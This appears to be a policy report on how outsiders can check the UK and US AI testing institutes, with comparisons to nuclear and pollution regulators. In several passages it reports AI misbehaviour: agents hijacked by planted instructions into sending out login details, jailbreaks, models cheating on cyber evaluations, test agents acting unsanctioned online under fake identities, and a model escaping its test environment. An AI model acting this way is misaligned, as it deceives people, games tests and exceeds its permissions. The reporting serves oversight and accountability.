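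The 14-hour figure is worth checking. In May AISI said that the longest task in its short suite was 12 hours, and that without the 2.5-million-token cap models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Two months later it calculated one at 50 million tokens using a penalised statistical fit, which keeps the estimate finite when a model solves nearly every task. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, 14 hours is an extrapolation that depends partly on how strong a penalty the analysts chose. The direction of the effect looks sound, but the exact number is much less certain.

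Budgets also matter to anyone worried about capture, because an institute that wanted to please a developer could set a low cap, report the resulting low score truthfully and leave out the cap. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, recommend that testers report performance across a range of budgets, describe their other choices and compare successive models at the same budgets. Outsiders can hold AISI to these recommendations because its own staff helped write them.

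### Rerunning the test with Inspect

AISI builds its evaluations in Inspect, software it released for free in 2024. It has since added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. An evaluation in Inspect needs a set of tasks, an agent (the model with its tools and instructions) and a scorer that checks whether each attempt succeeded. Inspect records the cost, the tokens used and what the model did at each step.

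A useful rerun would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a model that the institute has tested and the public can use.
2. Copy the institute's settings, including the agent, the token cap, the number of attempts and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong.
3. Compare the two success rates, allowing for the uncertainty in both.
4. Raise the cap and see whether the score keeps climbing.

If outsiders get the same result as the institute on a public model, the institute's result for an unreleased one becomes more believable, though still not verified. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that outside auditors develop tests on open models, which anyone can download and run, and then transfer them to closed ones.

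For the last step, one set of runs at a high spending cap is enough, because the log shows what the model had solved at each lower level of spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for cyber-attack and defence tasks. It gave agents an undisclosed spending limit, used Inspect to track the cost, and worked out how much each solved question had cost.

Outsiders cannot run some of an institute's tests. An institute has good reason to keep its hardest tasks private, because developers could otherwise train models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Running the tests can also cost more than many university groups can afford, since ten attempts at 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens.

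### Comparing evaluators and finding missing reports

Other organisations test the same models, and their results can expose a mistake. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, and METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months. The American research organisation RAND ran its own cyber tests and concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that capture-the-flag challenges may be close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's own counts of 3 in 10 for each model fit that view.

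Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence if they share tasks, software or access arrangements, because they can then make the same errors. AISI and the American centre have assessed some models together, so their joint results count as a single check.

Selective publication is harder to detect because it leaves nothing to compare. The method is to list the models that major developers have released and mark the ones that got a report. This is what the titles and summaries of AISI's posts yield up to 26 October 2026:

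| Developers | Models named |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Chinese developers | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K3 |
| Google, xAI, Meta | None |

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had studied more than 30 advanced systems over two years. By then, titles and summaries had named five. Google is the most interesting omission, because Google DeepMind had apparently given the institute Gemini 3 before its release.

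Outsiders can use the list to see where to ask questions, but it proves nothing about secret results. Charts inside the posts cover more models than the summaries mention. A missing report may mean that the developer refused access, that the test found little of interest or that somebody chose not to publish. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because an institute might leave out embarrassing results to keep its access or dull ones to attract attention. The same exercise has become nearly useless for the American centre, which has stopped publishing its research.

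### The dispute over DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the American centre, then still called CAISI, published a prominent evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded copies instead of using the company's online service. The results therefore apply to the models and not to how DeepSeek handles its users' data.

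| Subject | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted |
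| Jailbreaking | With a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models |
| Censorship | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open AI models, accused NIST, the centre's parent agency, of turning open science into a security scare. He stressed that the agency's report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He said his views on NIST's motives were opinion.

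Hartford is right that CAISI's published findings include no backdoor. In a simulation, hijacked agents followed an attacker's instructions to send out users' login details. That is a serious security weakness for anyone who builds products on the model, but it isn't spying by DeepSeek. His objection therefore weakens Lutnick's conclusion more than it weakens CAISI's measurements.

The cost finding is easier to dispute, because one comparison can't support a claim as broad as "DeepSeek models cost more." iHLS, a security news site, identified the cheaper American model as GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5. CAISI chose it because it performed at a similar level, which is a defensible way to compare prices. CAISI also acknowledged the comparison's limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

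iHLS also put the largest performance gap at up to 80% more tasks, where CAISI's summary has over 20%. Both could be true. A model that solves 45% of tasks beats one that solves 25% by 20 percentage points, and it also solves 80% more of them. Or iHLS may simply have made a mistake. Anyone checking a figure like this should look for the two raw scores. The fairest comparison to rerun is DeepSeek against gpt-oss, because outsiders can download both.

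NIST updated its page in November 2025 and left Lutnick's statement in place. CAISI's later work addressed some of the weaknesses. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick them afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad. It placed V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own report had V4 roughly level with them, on benchmarks that the company selected. CAISI also found that V4 cost less than other models of similar ability, which did not fit Lutnick's earlier remarks.

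CAISI's later findings on security and censorship are more mixed than those of 2025. It found that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The GLM-5.2 report is 21 pages long, with appendices on method. Some of its charts use error bars to show 95% confidence intervals, while others use them to show standard errors, which are about half as wide, so a careless reader could think some results are twice as precise as they are. For Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI used a larger set of questions about censorship and warned that the scores were not comparable with DeepSeek's.

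Britain's AI Security Institute provides an independent comparison for part of CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag. It judged GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI measured general ability, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, but CAISI may keep its findings about American ones private. Its public record will therefore be lopsided even if every test is sound.

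### What outsiders cannot check

Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Outsiders can help develop tests and can judge public evidence, but they cannot collect evidence from a model they cannot use. For an unreleased model, they have to take the institute's word for which version it tested, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities and how many attempts it made.

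The number of attempts in a test can be unclear. AISI's posts describe ten attempts by Mythos Preview at The Last Ones, while McFadyen and colleagues describe five attempts per task in the cyber data they reused. They probably analysed a subset, but only somebody with the logs could confirm which runs they counted. If institutes published their test plans in advance, outsiders could at least see whether the final report had left out anything in the plan. CAISI partly does this by committing to a fixed set of benchmarks.

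Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, matter just as much because they are the only way to detect cheating, which inflates scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Scores can also be too low. AISI has warned that a pass rate alone may hide software bugs or weak elicitation. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found models refusing to do the task and tools not working properly. An outsider who sees only "40% solved" cannot tell how many of the other attempts failed for those reasons. The institute's open-source tools include two for reading transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect, but they are of little use to outsiders without access to the transcripts.

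### When audits lead to change

An audit that finds a flaw does not always lead to a fix. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audits of AI systems published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples from journalism, civil society, law firms, regulators and consultancies. They found that concrete results, such as a product recall, redesign, ban or new policy, were fairly uncommon.

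One review of AI audits counts a study as an audit only if it examines a named target, measures it against stated expectations and aims at accountability, which excludes many papers that discuss fairness or safety in the abstract. It also treats communication and advocacy as a stage of the audit, because somebody has to take the results to people who can act on them. Auditors without a contract with their target struggle to get information, have no legal protection and may face retaliation or attacks on their methods.

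Most of those audits examined companies' products or the data behind them, and they predate today's AI institutes, so they are only indirect evidence about how to check a public body. One examined the models that the US tax agency, the IRS, used to choose whom to audit. In 2023 a separate group of researchers, some of them at the Treasury, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. Within months the agency accepted that there was a disparity and said it would cut back the type of audit largely responsible. Those researchers had the tax records, and senators were pressing the IRS for an answer. Outsiders who question an AISI test can ask MPs to press the institute, but they have no comparable data.

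## What have journalists and insiders brought to light about the institutes?

Outsiders cannot read an institute's logs or internal messages, so they depend on insiders who talk to journalists and, occasionally, on institutes that publish their own mistakes. Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders learned from these sources that companies were keeping unreleased models from the British institute, that the White House had told the American centre to stop publishing, and that AI agents in British tests had acted against real people on the live internet.

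### The access that companies had promised

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, he moved the conversation from economic opportunities to the risks of AI and got each of them to agree to give his government their latest models before release. New Statesman quoted him saying in a speech at London Tech Week that June that the labs would "give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", which need not mean access before release. Meta, which was not at the May meeting, joined a wider agreement on testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

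In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies were not keeping the promise. Four people close to the matter told it that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them first. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Google DeepMind appeared to be the only leading developer that had shared a model early.

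In an account of its work that year, the AI Security Institute said that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies", but it did not name the model. One outside commentator wrote that people at the institute and at a leading company had privately called the Politico story badly wrong. They said DeepMind was not alone in sharing models, but that they could say little because unreleased models are secret. Politico's anonymous sources and the commentator's contradicted each other, and there was no public record to check them against.

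The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reporting that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK AI Safety Institute the access it had asked for, as evidence that voluntary testing lacked enforcement power. The Commons science committee raised the same concern in May 2024. By November the AI Safety Institute had tested 16 models. Officials said a promised law, which Britain has still not passed, would make it easier to work with more companies (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*).

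Access did improve for a while. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times. It is hard to say how much the press contributed, because the institute had also hired well and built a reputation by then. Reports about Mythos 5.1 that September showed that the improvement was fragile. The obstacle in 2024 had been companies' reluctance to deal with several governments at once, but if Politico's later sources were right, in 2026 it was the White House.

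### How the American centre went quiet

The American centre's troubles came out piece by piece, and mostly through the press.

| When (2026) | What happened | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | Press reports |
| May | The Commerce Department took down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | The page disappeared, and unnamed sources later explained why |
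| June | Officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models | Unnamed sources |
| July | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months | Press reports |
| By November | Officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

The Wall Street Journal revealed the publication halt on 9 June in an article that Hindustan Times also ran, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. People familiar with the matter said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had ordered the halt while the government carried out President Trump's 2 June order on AI security. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not dispute the halt and said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

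*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, partly attributes Burns's removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Transformer argues that the White House had sidelined CAISI rather than threatened to close it. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's models a few days before the export ban in June, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Two people familiar with the centre said it kept testing models in private.

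In November the Associated Press also described the informal reporting line, and found that the centre still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions but sent a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his advisers. Critics feared officials might tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought staff working closer to the president might get more attention and money, which is plausible for an office whose budget had stayed at $10 million for three years.

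The centre has always answered to the Commerce secretary, so any loss of independence is a matter of degree, although the Associated Press describes it as an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre also did not stop publishing entirely. In July, it and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on NIST's website. The order may have allowed exceptions for joint work or for Chinese models.

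### The British institute reports on itself

The British institute disclosed its most embarrassing news itself. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in its tests had acted on the live internet in ways its testers had not sanctioned, and that this had affected real people and organisations. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, mentions an Anthropic model that took on "multiple fake identities".

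The AI Security Institute deserves credit for disclosing its own failure, because it had reasons to keep quiet. It had said in 2024 that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and few outsiders would have challenged that explanation. The disclosure could also have upset Anthropic, whose models the institute needs.

Few others could have discovered the incident. The people the agents approached might have noticed something odd, but they had little reason to suspect that a false identity belonged to a machine, let alone that it was part of a government test. Anthropic might have seen some of the activity if the model ran on its servers. Staff could also have gone to the press. Irwin recounts that Reuters learned in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that executives had known for weeks.

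Outside researchers can find similar behaviour in models that anyone can download. In August, one reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Outside researchers cannot do this when the model is unreleased or when only the institute can run the tests.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two independent evaluators published their own accounts alongside the company's, but the British institute published its own inquiry into the incident in its test. A parliamentary committee could ask for the logs, and the Information Commissioner could investigate if the agents had misused personal data. Anyone the agents had harmed could also complain to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, but a campaign group could not. People can complain only if they know what happened to them, so watchdogs could usefully ask whether the institute told everyone its agents had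 contacted, and how it decided whom to tell.

Ten members of Congress objected in September to relying on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. The objection applies equally to a government tester that alone decides which of its incidents to report.

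### Why the sources stay unnamed

Apart from the August disclosure, much of what outsiders know about the institutes' inner workings comes from anonymous sources. Politico cited four, Transformer two and the Associated Press two, while The Wall Street Journal did not give a number. Readers cannot tell whether the same person spoke to several outlets. If so, the four articles provide less evidence than they seem to.

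Sources also have motives. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials were upset with Cairncross for taking over work that the centre was already doing, and those officials had an obvious interest in a story that made him look heavy-handed. The story may still be true, and some of it is easy to check because a web page has vanished or a series of reports has stopped. An informal reporting line is much harder to check because it doesn't appear in an organisation chart.

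The Associated Press explained that its two sources, who had already left government, wanted to avoid repercussions for former colleagues still on staff, whom the administration might blame.

American law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to the public. They may even tell a journalist, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to take marshals off long flights. The justices held that an agency's own secrecy rules could not remove his protection.

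The law does not protect people who merely disagree with a lawful policy decision. Telling a centre to stop publishing or asking its staff to talk to the White House is probably such a decision. An official who leaked either would have to argue that it was an abuse of authority or endangered the public. Enforcement has also weakened. Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers in February 2025, and the board that hears their appeals had too few members to decide cases for much of that year.

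Going to Congress is safer, because a 1912 law guarantees federal employees the right to give it information. Democrats on the House science committee invite tips through an online form. At a hearing in July 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, displayed a chart that she said came from a source at the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research. According to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*, part of the chart described coordination with the White House as "outside of workflow". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had to respond publicly and denied that the White House chose which proposals received money. The committee can now check his denial against other documents.

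British civil servants have a similar but narrower protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or an attempt to conceal any of these. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter than those for telling an employer, but a leak to a journalist can qualify. In 2025 an employment tribunal ruled for Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official who had lost her job after giving the BBC information about the evacuation of Kabul. A careless test at the AI Security Institute would rarely breach a legal obligation, however, so the Act might not cover an official who exposed such a test. The Act also does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act, which covers subjects including intelligence and defence, has no public interest defence.

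The EU's employment rules cover staff at the European Commission's AI Office and protect those who report serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If nothing happens within a reasonable time, staff may go to the European Ombudsman or the president of the European Parliament, among others. The rules don't give the same protection to staff who go to a newspaper.

### From a news story to a subpoena

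On 26 June, 17 days after the Wall Street Journal's story about the publication halt, the Republican senator Ted Budd cited it in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. Budd (2026) asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" and praised its work on the security flaws of DeepSeek's models. He was concerned about American competitiveness, which is one reason the issue drew interest from both parties.

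Democrats followed. On 3 August five senators asked the administration to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models, and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They said that many questions remained about how officials would carry out Trump's June order on testing. Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked four things, with a deadline of 1 September:

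1. What justified the removal of the two directors, the deletion of the testing agreements from the website and the block on assessment reports?
2. How would the department respond to the security weaknesses that testers had found in Kimi K3?
3. How would it measure the risks of powerful Chinese models while the centre had no permanent director?
4. Would the centre test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

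The first question matters most to anyone watching the centre, but Khanna worded it inconsistently. He wrote early in his letter that Fall had resigned, and then, relying on press reports, asked why the White House had ousted him. An official who wanted to avoid the subject could correct the mistake and leave the rest unanswered. The other questions are mainly about China, so a full reply to them would reveal little about how the centre treats American companies.

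Khanna and the five senators belonged to the minority party, which cannot force a department to answer. Lofgren had faced the same problem for longer. In October, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), she complained to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced any documents in response.

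The elections of 3 November changed that balance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January. Committee majorities can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and WilmerHale expects the new chairs to use them.

On 12 November Lofgren, who is likely to chair the science committee, told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). She reminded the agencies that the Federal Records Act covers messages in encrypted apps and on personal devices. If the centre's staff do report informally to the White House, such messages may be the only evidence of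 it.

But the centre will have to compete for attention. Lofgren's list of oversight priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) covered research grants, withheld funds and the Environmental Protection Agency. She mentioned AI as a subject for legislation instead. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats want to investigate chip exports to China, so Lutnick may spend most of his time before Congress on that. Some incoming chairs are also lobbying against a special committee on AI, because it would take work away from their own committees. A subpoena can also lead to a long court dispute, especially if the White House claims executive privilege.

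Legislation may do more for outsiders than a hearing. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks it will need closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. The new majority could then require the centre to publish its reports, which Budd could only request, and a watchdog could cite that requirement if the reports stopped.

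## How have outsiders made regulators of nuclear power, pollution and personal data act?

For decades, critics of older regulators have been able to cite specific legal duties when officials do nothing. In the early 1970s a small group of scientists used the right to a licensing hearing to expose doubts inside the US nuclear regulator. American environmental groups sue when officials miss a deadline Congress set, and Europeans can take a data protection regulator to court for failing to deal with a complaint.

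### Nuclear power: questioning officials at a hearing

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to hold a hearing on a licence if anyone whose interests the decision might affect asked for one. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, an economics graduate studying electricity costs at Harvard, noticed an official announcement giving the public 30 days to ask for a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took it to the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group formed two years earlier at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which petitioned for a hearing hours before the deadline.

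*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a 1974 chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, gives the challengers' account. The official history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is more favorable to the officials, but the two accounts agree on most of the facts.

The dispute was about what happens when a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so an emergency system has to flood the core within about a minute or the fuel may melt. Designers relied on computer models to show that the flooding would work. In late 1970 and early 1971 the AEC tested the flooding on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a real reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.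 The NRC history stresses that the model differed markedly from a real reactor, but concedes that the result cast doubt on the methods behind the predictions. It also says the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) heard about the tests from a Chicago group that was opposing reactors around Lake Michigan, and it publicised them in July 1971. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had hurriedly issued "interim criteria" for emergency cooling. UCS objected that the criteria assumed fuel rods would keep their shape in an accident. In experiments at the AEC's own Oak Ridge laboratory, rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. The AEC stopped funding those experiments in June 1971.

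Other groups were raising the same issue in other licensing hearings. In December 1971 the board considering the Indian Point 2 reactor, near New York, told the AEC that it had serious questions about the criteria. Every month of delay cost the electricity companies millions of dollars, so the AEC proposed to settle the matter in a single national hearing. The AEC wanted this hearing to be advisory, but lawyers for the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, got it to agree to decide on the evidence presented and to allow cross-examination. They did not get the power to compel witnesses or documents, which they would have had in a local hearing. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Kendall, an MIT physicist, did the coalition's technical analysis.

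The hearing opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. When the intervenors threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released staff memos it had been withholding. In one, written weeks before the interim criteria came out, two officials warned that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to base reactor licenses on the predictions. An Oak Ridge metallurgist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The manager of safety research at the Idaho test station said headquarters had made his laboratory remove from its reports almost everything about what the tests meant for real reactors. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, could not name any document he had consulted for his written testimony.

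Ford and Kendall told the hearing that their job was to help the AEC's engineers be heard, and they didn't claim to know more than those engineers. That is a useful precedent for AI, where staff who doubt an institute's decisions have mostly spoken to journalists anonymously. Speaking openly was risky, though. The critical memo's senior author lost his post as the hearing began, and the Idaho manager lost his after testifying, although the AEC denied that this was a reprisal.

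The intervenors lost much of their leverage when they accepted a national hearing. In the autumn of 1972, while the hearing was still going on, the AEC told its local boards to disregard emergency cooling and proceed with licensing 17 new plants. The final rule of December 1973 was only slightly stricter. Kendall called the proposed changes largely cosmetic, while the NRC history calls the revisions small but important.

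The hearing changed the agency more than it changed the rule. In 1973 a new AEC chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw, and he resigned. The following year Congress abolished the AEC and gave regulation to the NRC and research to a separate body. UCS deserves some of the credit, but the NRC history also cites disputes over radiation, hot water discharged into rivers, and nuclear waste. It adds that President Nixon asked for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo because he wanted reactors licensed faster.

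No AI safety institute has a comparable duty to hold a hearing, because none licenses anything. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must let a company put its case before fining it, but nobody else has that right. The British regulator that the Commons business committee proposed in November 2026 could block the release of a model. If ministers take up the idea, watchdogs could ask for a right to a hearing before the regulator approves or blocks a model.

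Industry and government tend to see such hearings as a source of delay. In March 2026 the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed deciding challenges to licences faster, partly in response to an order from President Trump. The NRC says the changes would preserve hearing rights and settle disputes over evidence within a few months. But they would also reduce the parties' duty to disclose documents to each other, and documents were what made the 1972 hearing so damaging.

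### Petitions that an agency has to answer

Anyone can also ask the NRC to act against a plant that already has a licence by filing a "2.206 petition", named after the rule that provides for it, 10 CFR 2.206 (NRC, *Enforcement Petition Process*). The responsible director must either start proceedings or explain in writing why not. In 2018 Ellen Ginsberg, general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, gave the commission a count of the petitions' results since 1975 (*Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*).

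| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but staff took some action on the subject | 51 | 12% |
| Denied | 266 | 65% |

A year earlier, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) had found that none of the 38 petitions from fiscal years 2013 to 2016 led to an order. The two findings are compatible, because the NRC can grant part of a petition without ordering a plant to do anything. Ginsberg argued that an order is the most extreme remedy and so a poor measure of success, which is reasonable because a company may fix a fault before anyone orders it to. But she also said that petitions often repeat concerns the NRC was already dealing with. If so, some of the action in the first two rows would have happened without a petition, and the 35% figure overstates what petitioners achieved.

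Petitioners told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the officials reviewing a petition could be the ones who had made the decision it challenged. The auditors found the grounds for rejecting petitions unclear. For example, staff could reject a petition if a "proceeding" on the subject was under way, but they had no consistent definition of the term. Petitioners also can't easily challenge a rejection in court. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and in 1989 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this to 2.206 petitions.

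Even insiders have used the procedure. In 2016 seven NRC employees who were worried about an electrical weakness in nuclear plants petitioned as private citizens, according to *UCS's Lochbaum*, a page by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear that relays the UCS's praise for the employees.

Neither the British nor the American AI institute has a duty to answer petitions. An outsider can ask the British institute to retest a model, but the institute need not give reasons for declining. A duty to answer would be the easiest of the nuclear arrangements to copy, because the NRC's duty comes from its own regulations. The British institute could publish a policy promising a reasoned reply, and the courts would generally expect it to keep that promise.

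### France's right to be told

A French law of 13 June 2006 gave the public a right to information and required the nuclear industry and its overseers to be transparent, according to *L'information et l'association des publics*, part of the 2024 report by the nuclear regulator, ASN. The law also gave legal status and powers to the local information commissions at nuclear sites. Operators and the regulator must give a commission the documents it needs for its work, subject to legal protections for secrets. The French government (2019) set out detailed rules by decree after consulting the regulator and the commissions' national federation.

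A commission includes local politicians, environmental groups, employees' representatives, business people and experts, according to ASNR (2026), France's present nuclear regulator. If the site is near a border, the neighbouring country also sends representatives. The regulator and the operator may attend meetings. France has 35 commissions. According to *Amendement n° CE182*, a proposal by Cordier, Cinieri and other members of parliament, they question the operators and the regulator, commission their own analyses, monitor the environment and take part in inspections.

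This comes close to two of the rights that Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups, access to the regulator's information and a seat in its discussions. The commissions advise on decisions but don't make them, and they can't sue in the regulator's place. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, and their towns may depend on the plant for jobs and tax revenue. The commissions are also short of money. A parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale in 2011 put their average budget at €20,000 a year, when a commission needed about €150,000.

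In a joint statement for the law's twentieth anniversary in June 2026, the commissions' federation, the regulator and the national committee on nuclear transparency called the law a decisive turning point (ANCCLI, 2026). All three owe their legal status to that law, so their praise is weak evidence that the commissions have changed how the regulator behaves. The commissions have at least lasted, and their members don't have to win a lawsuit each time they want an answer.

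No AI safety institute has to inform a standing group of outsiders in this way. The nearest arrangement is the EU's advisory forum, whose members cannot demand documents. France's AI institute, INESIA, set up in 2025, apparently has nothing similar. An AI commission would also be harder to fill than a nuclear one, because AI models, unlike reactors, have no neighbours with an obvious claim to a seat.

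### Pollution: suing over a missed date

American environmental law lets outsiders sue the regulator. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue particular rules by particular dates. Anyone who gives 60 days' notice can sue the agency for failing to perform a duty over which it has no discretion. In such a "deadline suit", the claimant only has to show that the law set a date and the EPA missed it, so the judge need not decide how dangerous a pollutant is.

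Seven major environmental laws allow these suits, according to *Environmental Litigation* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Yeatman's *Deadline Citizen Suits* (2014) describes the deadlines and the suits as parts of a single design to control captured agencies. Congress gave the EPA precise instructions and allowed more people to enforce them. Yeatman believes the idea has outlived its usefulness.

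Once the EPA has missed a deadline, it has little to argue about and often settles. Its lawyers consider the cost of the case, the chances of winning and the terms they could negotiate. In *Sierra Club et al v. Regina McCarthy* (2015), a typical case from the federal court in northern California, the EPA had failed to decide on time which parts of the country met its 2010 standard for sulphur dioxide. The Sierra Club and others sued, and the two sides proposed a settlement with binding deadlines for every remaining area. Several states objected, but the judge approved it as fair and reasonable.

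Official figures suggest that deadline suits influence the EPA's work but don't dominate it. Of the 32 major rules that the agency issued between the end of May 2008 and the start of June 2013, nine followed settlements of such suits, all under the Clean Air Act. GAO found that none of the seven settlements dictated what a rule would contain. They set timetables, and some left the EPA free to decide that no rule was needed. The latest of the nine rules, on emissions from oil refineries, came 23 years after the date Congress had set, according to High Country News. Between 1995 and 2010, the government defended the EPA in about 155 environmental cases of all kinds each year, according to an earlier GAO report.

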